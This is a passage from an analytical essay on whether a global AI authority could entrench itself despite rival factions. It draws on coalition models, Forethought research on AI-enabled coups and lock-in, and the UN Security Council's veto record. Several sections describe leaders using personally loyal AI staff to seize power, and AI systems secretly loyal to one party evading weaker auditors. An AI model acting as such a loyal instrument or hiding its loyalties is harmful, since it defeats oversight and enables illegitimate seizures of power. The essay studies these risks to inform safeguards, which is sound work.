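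Boix and Svolik also explain why dictators set up councils and legislatures. Regular meetings let allies check whether the ruler is keeping his promises, so they are less likely to rebel over a mistaken suspicion. Boix and Svolik found that leaders of dictatorships with such institutions last longer and survive economic downturns better. This is a problem for the sceptic's argument, because factions that monitor one another through a council may help a regime survive. But the institutions work only while the allies could still rebel. When power shifts far enough towards the ruler, he abandons the institutions.

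Allies must also be able to act together. According to *Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain*, a study of elites in non-democracies, some dictators rule tyrannically and go unpunished because the elites around them lack cohesion, while weaker but cohesive elites can restrain a powerful leader. Factions that cannot agree on a policy for the authority may also be unable to agree on how to stop its director-general.

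### Powers of 3, 4 and 5

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked in "Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies" (2008) who ends up in control when nobody can enforce a promise. In their model, each member has a fixed amount of power. Under majority rule, a group with more than half the total can throw out everyone else, who then lose their power permanently. The winners share the benefits in proportion to their power, so each prefers to be in a winning group with as little total power as possible. But members look ahead, so nobody joins a group that will throw them out later.

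Suppose the authority's head of licensing has 3 units of power, its head of inspections has 4 and its director-general has 5. The units might represent the staff who would follow each of them in a power struggle. Winning takes more than 6 of the 12 units, so no one can rule alone, but any two could remove the third. The stronger of those two would then have more than half of the remaining power and could remove the weaker. The head of licensing therefore refuses to join either colleague, and the head of inspections refuses to join the director-general. No pair can form, so all three stay.

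They need not share any aim or trust one another for this to last. It lasts because they do not trust one another.

If the director-general gains control of an AI workforce that raises her power from 5 to 8, she has more than half of the new total of 15 and can throw out both colleagues. She rules alone once her power exceeds 7, the sum of theirs. At exactly 7, all three stay. The other two could outvote her while she still has 5 or 6, but the distrust that kept all three in place also prevents them from acting in time. The head of licensing has no reason to help, because she would be the next one the head of inspections threw out.

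| Powers of the members | Who ends up in control (majority rule) |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three |
| 3, 4, 7 | All three |
| 3, 4, 8 | The 8 alone |
| 3, 4, 5, 8 | The 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | The 13 alone |

Adding a fourth member makes extra power dangerous to whoever holds it. Suppose the director-general has 8 units of power and her rivals have 3, 4 and 5. The rivals together hold 12 of the 20 units and can form a stable trio without her, so they throw her out. She is safe from them only once she has at least 12 units, and she needs more than 12 to rule alone. She would therefore want to gain her AI workforce quickly, or without the others noticing how strong it had become.

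Acemoglu and his colleagues showed that under majority rule, a ruling group whose members have nearly equal power is stable only if its size is one less than a power of two (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on). A group of four or five, for example, contains a majority of three that would be stable alone, so those three throw out the rest.

Making expulsion harder does not always protect the weak. Suppose expelling anyone takes more than two-thirds of the total power. The members with 4 and 5 units together hold three-quarters of the 12 units, so they can expel the head of licensing, who has 3. The member with 5 units then holds only five-ninths of the remaining power, too little to expel the member with 4, so the pair is stable. But the director-general would now need more than 14 units, rather than more than 7, to rule alone against colleagues with 3 and 4.

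*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes the usual state of many non-democratic regimes as a balance between factions that cannot defeat one another. Even members of the elite who are out of power may prefer to keep what they have rather than challenge the system. Such a regime can survive as long as the balance lasts, even though the sceptic is right that it contains rival factions.

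The numbers are less precise than they look, because no one can measure the power of a head of inspections to the nearest unit. Real rivals also start fights that they lose. Finally, the model treats expulsion as permanent, which is roughly true for an official who loses her department but not for a government that leaves an international body, because the government still has its army.

### The case that AI removes the supporters

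In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider what would happen if leaders did not need supporters at all. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Essential supporters such as the army have launched many past coups, or stood aside while others did. If AI systems that shared an institution's goals performed all its critical functions, nobody would be left to rebel in this way. They argue that an uprising against the regime's defenders would also fail if the regime were far stronger than its population.

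The AI staff would have to keep the same goals for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could restart systems from a well-tested state, or ask many copies with slightly different experiences to judge a hard question and follow the majority. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within. They admit they have no argument that rules out every source of drift, and they are assessing what is feasible rather than predicting what will happen.

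Finnveden returned to the subject with Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe how a leader with personally loyal AI staff could ignore strikes and would not have to fear soldiers or civil servants refusing illegal orders. After taking power, the leader could replace even the allies who had helped. Only part of the army would have to be machines, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not intervene.

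Davidson and colleagues do not expect this loyalty to arise by default. Officials and the public would press for AI systems that obey the law, particularly in the armed forces. But heads of state could use their legitimate authority to demand that the systems follow their orders. A war or a pandemic could also weaken scrutiny just when governments were rushing to deploy the systems.

Human subordinates also force leaders to choose between ability and loyalty. Egorov and Sonin explain that competent subordinates are more likely to betray a dictator, so dictators often end up with loyal but incompetent subordinates and poor information. Skilled AI systems with no ambitions of their own would spare a leader this choice. That would weaken another reason to expect a permanent authority to decay, which is that it would slowly fill with flatterers.

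*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without a coup. People influence governments and economies explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need human labour and thought. Even monstrous past regimes relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic needs. A state that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits would have much less reason to represent its citizens.

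On this account, nobody has to plan the change. Organisations that keep people in charge may lose out to faster and cheaper competitors, and an authority under pressure to keep up with AI developers could automate one office after another for legitimate reasons. But Kulveit and colleagues also warn that AI labour may become too fast and complex for people to oversee. The director-general might then overcome staff opposition but be unable to control the systems that replaced the staff.

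Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, quantifies the role of leverage in a bargain between people and AI systems that do not care about them. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as before, and that this quarter is enough to keep human work going. The AI systems can gain by handing over that quarter only if they could achieve less than three-quarters of their full output without people. Once the AI systems need no human help, people can keep their quarter only if they could destroy more than a quarter of that output.

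Mohseni points out that if AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it. The model is therefore also a rough guide to a director-general's dealings with the factions around her. They can bargain with her if she needs their work or they can do her serious damage.

### Which factions would lose most

Bureaucratic factions have the most to lose from being replaced by AI, because nearly all their leverage comes from their work. The inspectors in the earlier example had leverage because they could withhold findings that no one else had. AI inspectors that reported directly to the council would remove that leverage. A few people would still have to write, test and update the AI systems' instructions. They would form a much smaller faction than the old inspectorate, but they might know things that no one on the council could check.

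For personal factions, the effect depends on who controls the AI staff. A deputy director who built her following by hiring three hundred people would have no posts left to offer. A director-general who controlled the AI staff might no longer need a following. Automation could therefore destroy most personal factions and leave one leader as strong as a large faction, with no members to keep happy. This is the case in which the director-general's 5 becomes an 8.

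National blocs depend least on the authority's staff, because their armies, money and computing power are outside the authority. Member states could still withhold funding or threaten to destroy its data centres. A director-general who had become more powerful than all her colleagues might still be weak compared with a single large state.

This protection could shrink. Mohseni assumes that as AI systems become more capable, any given damage people can inflict on them becomes a smaller fraction of their output. Governments would need AI of comparable strength to keep their leverage. If they moved most of their frontier computing power to the authority's sites, they would give up some of that leverage unless they could still shut down or destroy the sites.

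Automation inside the member states could also make the national blocs more rigid. Deadlocks in the authority may end when a government loses an election or when its officials persuade it to change its position. A leader with an AI army and civil service could ignore both voters and officials. If several members had such leaders, the blocs might keep the same demands for decades, and any veto protecting the authority's powers would last longer.

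### Who writes the instructions

Since national blocs would survive, they would have strong reason to fight over the AI staff's instructions. Suppose the council orders an inspection, the director-general forbids it on security grounds, and the charter is unclear. One bloc wants the systems to obey the council, another wants them to obey the director-general, who comes from its region, and a third wants them to follow the charter as its founders understood it. With human staff, the blocs could leave the question open and let officials improvise. AI staff would also respond to the order in some way, and whoever had set their priorities beforehand, or failed to set them, would have influenced that response.

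In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a government buys military robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. In some situations the robots then carry out illegal orders. An international charter would probably leave more gaps than a national constitution, because diplomats often settle for vague wording when they cannot agree on anything more precise.

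After the founding, the blocs could reopen their argument over the AI's instructions each time the authority replaced an obsolete model. As with the charter, the outcome would depend on what happened if they failed to agree. If the old instructions stayed in force until every bloc agreed to change them, the bloc that had done best at the start could refuse. If the instructions lapsed after ten years, any bloc could threaten to block new ones and leave the authority without a working staff.

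Several safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* would keep any one person from gaining all the leverage. Davidson and colleagues want developers to set rules against AI systems helping with coups and to let independent groups test whether the systems follow them. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one provider and to prevent any single person from directing enough of it to seize power. In the three-person example, this would mean keeping the director-general at or below 7.

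An authority might therefore let each of three blocs supply and audit a third of its security systems. This would restore some of the mutual restraint that human factions used to provide, but also their power to obstruct, since a bloc that could stop a coup could probably also stop an inspection.

### Rivals who build their own enforcer

Rivals might also agree on a single set of instructions and make it very hard to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest, speculatively, that groups with serious disagreements could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise between them, then give these systems enough military power to enforce it in future. If this worked, a divided founding group could entrench a bargain even if its members never came to share a worldview.

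An AI enforcer that all sides trusted would fill a gap in theories of dictatorship. Boix and Svolik argue that rulers and their allies must rely on the threat of rebellion because no independent authority can enforce their deal. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) add that a ruler truly shares power only when he gives up enough of it that breaking his promise would hurt him, for example by empowering an outside enforcer. This leads to a Catch-22 where institutions are weak, because weak institutions cannot make the concession believable. A trusted AI enforcer could make it believable, and the parties would no longer need to be able to overthrow one another.

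Bargains between armed rivals can last a long time without machines to enforce them. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine explain why regimes founded by rebels are typically extremely durable. During a long war, rebel leaders have to give their commanders real control, which makes later promises to share power believable. A global AI authority would have no such shared war, so its members might have more use for an artificial enforcer.

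Suppose the three blocs agree that large AI projects need a licence, that no bloc may hold more than 40 per cent of the permitted computing power, and that all three must consent to any change. AI systems enforce these terms. Twenty years later two blocs want a different division, but the third refuses and the systems keep enforcing the original terms.

The difficult part is reaching the bargain. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that coordinating and agreeing with other actors looks like a significantly larger obstacle than economic cost. This is a strong point for the sceptic, since factions could prevent permanence by never agreeing on what to make permanent. But it applies only until a deal is made, and the founders would not need to settle everything at once. They could first make their institutions stable for a few decades, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out, and decide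 later what to preserve for longer.

Unequal growth could either help or prevent an agreement. Mohseni draws on an older idea from the study of war, that a growing power's promises are hard to believe because it could break them later, so a weakening rival may choose to fight early. An AI enforcer could make such promises credible and remove that reason to fight. But the rising party might prefer to wait, since it expects better terms later without having to bind itself.

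Each bloc would also have to trust the enforcer to treat it fairly. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems may be secretly loyal to one party, and that auditors with weaker AI may fail to detect this. The bloc with the least advanced AI would therefore find it hardest to tell whether the enforcer was reliable, even though it would gain the most from a reliable one. That bloc might insist on an off-switch, but then the other blocs could no longer be sure that the bargain would hold.

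A permanent authority can still allow some change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe institutions that resist every source of change except those their founders endorse, such as democratic voting. The three blocs could include such a vote, provided they agreed on who would vote and how large a majority would be needed.

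## The record of the UN Security Council

The UN Security Council provides some evidence of what governments do after living with vetoes for eighty years. Formal models cannot show this, though they can show that vetoes preserve arrangements few people like. The Council can order every UN member to stop trading with a country and can authorise a war. Rival great powers have shared control of it since 1946, so if national blocs prevent an institution from forming a stable will, the effect ought to be visible here.

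### Nine votes and no veto

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit on the Council permanently. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, elects ten other states for two-year terms. A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine of the fifteen votes, and it fails if any permanent member votes against it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain. China and Russia did so on 11 March 2026, when the other thirteen members voted to condemn Iran's strikes on its Gulf neighbours.

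Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but no member can veto them. On 12 March 2026 the Council voted on whether to hear a briefing about sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for it, China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The briefing went ahead. On 17 September the votes split the same way on a proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring the same sanctions, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). This vote was on substance, so the votes against by China and Russia counted as vetoes and the proposal failed.

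The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on the veto at the Yalta Conference in February 1945. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the research organisation Security Council Report, explains their reasons. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any council member could block action, which caused gridlock, so a veto for only five states looked like an improvement. The League had also suffered because the United States never joined, and a veto gave the great powers a reason to take part. Finally, the Council might need the great powers' armies to enforce its decisions, and they refused to let other countries commit those armies.

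Smaller states objected at the San Francisco Conference later that year. Some argued that the veto violated the equality of sovereign states, and that a fixed list of permanent members would make it hard for the UN to adapt as power shifted. Tom Connally, an American senator, told the doubters they could go home and report they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy of the draft.

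The founders of an AI authority would probably face a similar ultimatum. The authority could do little without the states where the leading AI developers are based, and those states could demand a veto as a condition of joining, much as the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto for the Baruch Plan. Smaller states would also have more reason to worry about a fixed list than they did with the Security Council, since the ranking of AI powers might change completely within a decade.

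### How often permanent members use the veto

By the end of 2025, permanent members had cast 320 vetoes, which blocked 264 draft resolutions and amendments. The Soviet Union and then Russia cast 155, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 21 and France 18. The other two were cast in private meetings, and the official records do not show who cast them.

Vetoes have become more frequent since the years just after the Cold War. Security Council Report counts 36 vetoes on 30 drafts from 1990 to 2014, and 47 on 37 drafts from 2015 to 2024. The average therefore rose from about 1.4 vetoes a year to 4.7. There were four in 2025. In 2026 China and Russia jointly vetoed a draft about shipping in the Strait of Hormuz in April and the extension of the Iran panel in September, and Russia alone vetoed a draft on Western Sahara on 30 October. These five vetoes bring the total to 325, on 267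 drafts and amendments. (*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) has a total of 320 as of 7 April, two fewer than this count would give for that date, because it leaves out the two private vetoes.)

The number of vetoes is an unreliable measure of division because it depends heavily on who expects to be outvoted. Between 1946 and 1965 the Soviet Union used its veto often and the United States never did. Most UN members then leaned towards the West, so the United States seldom needed a veto. After dozens of former colonies joined, the majority changed, and the United States cast its first veto in March 1970. It has cast more than any other permanent member since then, most often to protect Israel. About a fifth of all vetoes blocked countries from joining the UN and had nothing to do with war or sanctions. The Soviet Union cast most of those.

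The alignments have also changed. France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981, but France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since December 1989. The People's Republic of China vetoed alone in its early years on the Council, apart from one joint veto with the Soviet Union in 1972. Since 2007 it has vetoed only with Russia. A bloc in the Council can therefore be quite stable for fifteen or twenty years and later dissolve.

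The 1990s are the best evidence that the voting rule does not produce deadlock by itself. The rule and the five permanent members were the same as before, but vetoes blocked only ten drafts, the fewest in any decade of the UN's history. The United States was much stronger than any rival, and Russia was on better terms with the West than the Soviet Union had been. Veto player theory would predict this, because a veto matters only when its holders want different things.

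### Drafts that never reach a vote, and resolutions that pass

Diplomats who expect a veto may not ask for a vote. People at the UN call this a hidden or pocket veto, and official veto counts leave it out. In May 2026, for example, Bahrain and the United States had a finished draft on clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), it apparently had 138 co-sponsors, more than two-thirds of the UN's members, but China and Russia expressed concerns and the sponsors never put it to a vote. In the first half of that year, the Council did not vote on any drafts about Ukraine, the occupied Palestinian territory, Myanmar or Sudan.

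The Council also issues presidential statements, which require the agreement of all fifteen members, so any member can block one without a veto. It adopted 220 of them from 2011 to 2020, an average of 22 a year. In the first half of 2026 it adopted two, both on cooperation with Arab regional organisations. Members gave up on at least five others, including statements on Somalia and the rule of law, in some cases after weeks of negotiation.

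Veto counts can also make the Council look more paralysed than it is. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a renewal of the UN's permission to send aid across the border into Syria. Within days the Council approved the shorter renewal Russia had wanted, so the veto was part of a negotiation that ended in agreement. Russian diplomats have defended the veto power by arguing that it forces members to compromise. They also complain that other states sometimes propose drafts to make the country that blocks them look bad, and some vetoes probably do reflect this tactic.

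The Council passes far more resolutions than permanent members veto. From 2014 to 2023 it adopted 589, 494 of them (84 per cent) unanimously. Many of these renewed peacekeeping missions or sanctions. Even during the Cold War it agreed on mandatory sanctions against Southern Rhodesia and an arms embargo on South Africa, despite repeated Western vetoes on both subjects. In June 2026 all fifteen members supported a resolution, written by Denmark and Pakistan, to hold people accountable for crimes against peacekeepers.

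Agreement has become harder, however. The share of resolutions with unanimous support fell to 65 per cent in 2024, 61 per cent in 2025 and 57 per cent in the first half of 2026. The Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991.

These figures partly support the sceptic. The Council could not hold a consistent aim on Syria, and Russia vetoed 18 draft resolutions on the war there from 2011 onwards. But the Council has followed the same policies for years on subjects that its permanent members agree on or don't much care about. An AI authority might similarly be deeply divided over who gets the best chips but united on stopping small states and criminal groups from building dangerous systems. To those states and groups, the authority would seem to act with a consistent aim.

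### How the veto protects itself

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly. Two-thirds of UN members (129 of 193) must then ratify it, including every permanent member of the Security Council. If 192 countries ratified an amendment to abolish the veto and France refused, the veto would stay. Each permanent member can therefore stop the other four from removing its veto, however divided the five become.

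The procedure does allow some change. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen. The Republic of China, then holding China's seat, was the only permanent member to vote in favour, but all five ratified the amendment within two years. They gave way to pressure from the newly independent states on a reform that did not affect their vetoes. Two permanent seats have also changed hands without an amendment. The People's Republic took over China's seat in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat and veto when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members.

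Council members have largely stopped following the Charter's one real limit on the veto. Article 27(3) requires a member that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, though not when it votes on sanctions or force. Security Council Report cites a tally of eight cases between 1946 and 1951 in which members obeyed this rule. A later scholar found sixteen cases between 1952 and 1990 in which they did not. In 1960 Argentina cited the rule when it stayed out of a vote on Israel's capture of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann on Argentine soil, but this has been extremely rare since. When Russia vetoed a draft about its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member said in the meeting that Russia should have abstained. The four other permanent members may have kept quiet to avoid having their own votes questioned in future disputes.

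So the rivals shared an interest in not enforcing a rule that might one day restrain them, and acting on it took hardly any coordination. The rule is still in the Charter, but no one outside the Council had the power to apply it. A rule in an AI authority's charter that "no member shall vote on its own inspection" could fail in the same way unless someone other than the members decided when it applied.

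Campaigns for voluntary restraint have had little effect so far. France and Mexico have asked the permanent members to give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The proposal has the support of 107 states, but France is the only permanent member among them. Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of each veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Members that cast vetoes have all chosen to speak at these meetings, where other states can criticise them. Still, by the summer of 2026 Security Council Report had counted 25 vetoes on 18 drafts since the practice began, which is about four drafts a year and no improvement on the decade before.

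### Uniting for Peace

The United States and its allies found a way round the Soviet veto in 1950. When North Korea invaded the South that June, the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council, so it could recommend military help for South Korea. He came back in August and blocked further action. On 3 November the General Assembly responded with the Uniting for Peace resolution, which allows it to take up a matter and recommend collective measures, including armed force, when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting.

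Nine members of the Council can refer a conflict to the Assembly in this way. The referral is a procedural vote, so nobody can veto it. A majority of the Assembly can also call an emergency session without the Council. In either case, recommendations need two-thirds of the members voting. The Council has referred a conflict eight times, most recently after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the Assembly has acted on its own five times.

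The procedure is weak because the Assembly can only recommend action. In autumn 1956 it held two emergency sessions within days of each other. The first was about the British, French and Israeli attack on Egypt, where Britain and France had used their vetoes in the Council. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the first armed UN peacekeeping force, and the invaders withdrew. The second was about the Soviet invasion of Hungary. The Assembly called on the Soviet Union to withdraw, but it stayed. The outcomes differed mainly because the United States put heavy financial pressure on Britain but was not willing to fight the Soviet army.

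The Assembly has used Uniting for Peace to recommend force only once, over Korea in February 1951, and lawyers still disagree about whether that recommendation added anything to what the Council had already decided. The Assembly has been more successful at setting up institutions that do not need to coerce anyone. In November 2022 it recommended an international register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and six months later the Council of Europe created one. The Assembly has also acted on issues blocked in the Council without using Uniting for Peace, as in 2016, when it set up a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria.

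States that design a procedure for bypassing the veto may later lose control of that procedure. In 1950 the United States could count on a friendly General Assembly. In 1997 the Assembly used the same procedure to open an emergency session on Israeli actions in the occupied Palestinian territory, and it has reopened that session several times, often over American objections. If the founders of an AI authority let a broad assembly override the vetoes of the leading AI states, they would need to consider who might have a majority in that assembly forty years later.

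### A rule that no veto could stop

The most ambitious attempt to design a way around the veto began in 2015, when Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any resolution to restore sanctions.

The negotiators solved this by changing what the Council would vote on. Under resolution 2231, any party to the deal could complain to the Council that Iran had seriously broken its promises. The Council then had thirty days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it didn't, the old sanctions came back into force automatically, which the diplomats called "snapback". Russia could not veto their return, because a veto can only block a resolution and none was needed. A Western power could bring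 the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution to continue the relief. The renewal clause in the example of the thirty-member authority works the same way.

An automatic rule still depends on others agreeing that it has been properly triggered. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and two years later tried to trigger the snapback, which would have automatically restored UN sanctions on Iran. Nearly all the other Council members replied that it had no right to do so after leaving, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

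In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which were still parties to the deal, triggered the mechanism. The sanctions came back on 27 September, three weeks before resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October. Russia and China argued that the three countries lacked standing to use the mechanism and had not followed the correct procedure. They hold that all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October, and have said repeatedly that they do not consider themselves bound.

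The snapback had also revived the two bodies that used to supervise the sanctions. One was a committee of all fifteen Council members, known as the 1737 Committee after the resolution that created it in 2006. The other was a panel of independent experts who investigate violations. Because the members decide by consensus on the committee's reports and on who joins the panel, Russia and China could block supervision of the sanctions even though they had been unable to stop the sanctions from returning.

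### The fight over committee chairs

The resulting dispute soon spread to matters unrelated to Iran. The Council manages its sanctions through committees, usually chaired by elected members. All fifteen members must approve the chairs, and they confirm none until they agree on the whole list. The elected members proposed a list for 2026 by October 2025, and the permanent members took until late December to respond. The United States objected to Colombia as chair of the committee on Haiti, apparently because President Trump was quarrelling with Colombia's president, and Colombia gave up its claim. Russia and China then refused any list that included the 1737 Committee, which they say no longer exists, while the Western powers refused any list without it.

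Colombia tried to broker a compromise, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Members would agree informally on a chair for the Iran committee, and the committee would then meet and appoint the chair itself. The Council could publish a list of the other committees' chairs without mentioning Iran. France, the United Kingdom and the United States accepted this and dropped their demand for a single package, and most other members also agreed. Russia and China refused, apparently because a meeting of the Iran committee would have implied that the committee existed.

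Since January, the state holding the Council's monthly presidency had done the chairs' most urgent work. The Council created this emergency arrangement in 2023 and first needed it in 2025, when members took until late May to agree on a list of chairs. The presidents processed requests for exemptions and chaired some meetings, but the committees could not hear from their experts between reports. A working group on children in armed conflict had already fallen seven country reports behind. The arrangement also let national policy affect routine tasks. China, which held the presidency in May, preferred not to circulate a report on the Iran committee's work, so Colombia circulated it as president in June.

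Some members apparently did not want the stand-in arrangement to work too well, because that might have removed the pressure to agree. Anyone who writes default rules faces this dilemma. If the committees had run smoothly without chairs, Russia and China could have held out without disrupting anyone's work. Because the committees ran badly, all fifteen members were affected, and the two holdouts seem to have minded least. *Security Council Report* suggests alternatives, such as assigning committees by alphabetical order or by lot, or letting a vice-chair take over when a chair leaves. But members would have to agree to them, and some would dislike losing their choice of committee.

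On 19 August 2026, the ten elected members and the five countries due to join them in January called the delay the longest in the Council's history. Massoud (2026) reports in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, thought Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for the sanctions.

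The expert panel's mandate was due to run out on 26 September, and the United States proposed a one-year extension. Russia and China vetoed the extension on 17 September, which abolished the panel. The panel had had no experts since its revival in 2025. The members had been unable to agree on appointments for a year, and in April Russia and China had rejected the candidates that UN staff proposed.

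The sanctions, which freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, remained in effect after the vote (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). On 1 October the General Assembly held its required debate on the veto, while the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). No settlement of the dispute over the chairs had been reported by early December. Two permanent members of the Council still considered the sanctions void, although most members regarded them as law.

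Snapback therefore only partly achieved what its designers wanted. It removed the veto from one decision, but Russia and China used the many smaller decisions that followed, because each appointment and report gave them another chance to refuse. An AI-run administration might offer far fewer such chances. If AI systems had been monitoring the sanctions under standing instructions, the Council would not have needed to agree on any experts, and monitoring could have started on the day the sanctions returned.

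### Deadlock and expiry dates

Since 2023, deadlock in the Council has ended some measures and left others in force, depending mostly on whether the Council had to renew them.

| Measure | Renewal needed? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Mali | Yes | Ended in August 2023 after a Russian veto |
| Sanctions on North Korea | No | Still in force |
| Expert panel on North Korea | Yes | Ended in April 2024 after a Russian veto |
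| Restored sanctions on Iran | No | Still in force, though Russia and China reject them |
| Expert panel on Iran | Yes | Ended in September 2026 after Russian and Chinese vetoes |
| Peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara | Yes | Ended in October 2026 after a Russian veto |

The UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran remain in force, although the experts who monitored them no longer do so. Russia now opposes both sanctions regimes and would probably vote to lift them, but any Western permanent member could veto such a resolution.

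The Western Sahara mission ended even though the United States and Russia had each proposed keeping it for at least another six months. The UN sent peacekeepers there in 1991 to monitor a ceasefire and help prepare a referendum, which has never taken place. On 30 October 2026, the Council voted on two drafts. The American draft endorsed autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty and would have closed the mission at the end of April 2027. It won eleven votes, but Russia vetoed it, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026). The Russian draft would have extended the mission for a year, but it got only three votes, with one against and eleven abstentions. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, notes that the United States did not need its veto. Because the Council adopted neither draft, the mission's mandate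 expired the next day.

The Security Council's record supports the case for expiry dates in an AI authority's charter, but it also shows their risk. Whoever can block a renewal can close an institution that everyone else finds useful, or ask for favours for keeping it open. In March 2026 the Council closed a UN mission in Yemen, largely because of American concerns, and it plans to close another in Lebanon at the end of the year at American insistence. An AI authority that lapsed in the same way might leave dangerous projects without inspectors, and a state with such a project would have an obvious motive to block the renewal.

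Any expiry date for the whole AI authority would also have to be in its charter from the start. The UN's missions have expiry dates, but the UN Charter has none, and the Security Council's permanent members have no reason to add one.

### How far the comparison holds

The Council has never had the army its founders planned. Article 43 of the Charter called on members to make troops available through special agreements, but they never concluded any. The Council borrows peacekeepers from governments that volunteer them, and its sanctions work only if national customs officers and banks apply them. A large state that rejects a decision can usually ignore it. Russia and China, for example, can decline to enforce the sanctions on Iran and so do not need to repeal them.

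A strong AI authority might have its own inspectors or control the computing power that developers need, so that, unlike the Council, it could enforce its decisions without much help from national governments. The Council is therefore a better guide to how rivals reach decisions than to what happens when someone tries to take power from an institution. States have complained about the veto for eighty years without rebelling against the Council, probably in part because they can tolerate a body that rarely forces them to do anything. If it had been able to shut down their power stations, they might have fought much harder to change it, or might have destroyed it.

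The Council may have lasted because of its vetoes or because of its weakness, and one institution's history is not enough to tell which. The League of Nations also gave its members vetoes, yet several great powers left it in the 1930s and it collapsed. No permanent member of the Council has ever left the UN, perhaps because the veto guarantees that the Council cannot act against it. If so, the veto helps hold the organisation together even though it makes agreement harder, which weakens the case that factions alone would end an AI authority.

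Sceptics can rightly object that the Council survives mostly as a set of seats and procedures, which nobody fears. That is because the Council relies on states to carry out its decisions. Russia can sell weapons to Iran in defiance of the restored sanctions because it needs only a buyer and a ship. If an AI developer's chips ran only with the authority's permission, the developer could not ignore a ban in the same way, even if half the authority's members thought the ban had expired.

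## Case histories of staffing and appointments in international bodies

The UN's permanent staff carry out the Security Council's decisions. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids them to seek or accept instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. Governments have tried to get around this rule from the start. If it worked perfectly, a global AI authority that copied it could have a united secretariat under a divided council.

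### Whom the staff answer to

In the first plan for an international secretariat, Maurice Hankey, a British official, proposed that nine national secretaries, each with a staff from his own country, take turns serving the council of the League of Nations. Eric Drummond, the League's first secretary-general, instead hired officials who answered only to the League. In his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, Hammarskjöld (1961), then UN Secretary-General, credits Drummond with creating the first staff of this kind.

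The Soviet Union was one of the four powers that proposed Article 100 in 1945, and the San Francisco Conference accepted it unanimously. Delegates remembered how fascist Germany and Italy had pressured their nationals in the League's secretariat. Later that year, one government proposed that the UN hire nobody without the consent of the candidate's own country. Its delegate argued that governments would have more trust in staff they had approved. Most members refused, because a government that could block appointments could use that power to pressure the Secretary-General.

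The first serious test came in 1952 and 1953, when American authorities publicly investigated the loyalty of Americans who worked at the UN. According to Hammarskjöld, the charges concerned a small number of people and rested mostly on inference. The UN held that dismissing someone merely because a government suspected them would mean taking instructions from that government. Hammarskjöld says the United States accepted this principle in its later procedures.

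Hammarskjöld had an obvious interest in presenting the episode as a victory. His predecessor, Trygve Lie, had dismissed American staff who refused to answer a Senate subcommittee's questions. The UN's own tribunal later ruled that several of the dismissals were unlawful. The rule survived, but it did not protect those employees' jobs when the UN's largest funder wanted them dismissed.

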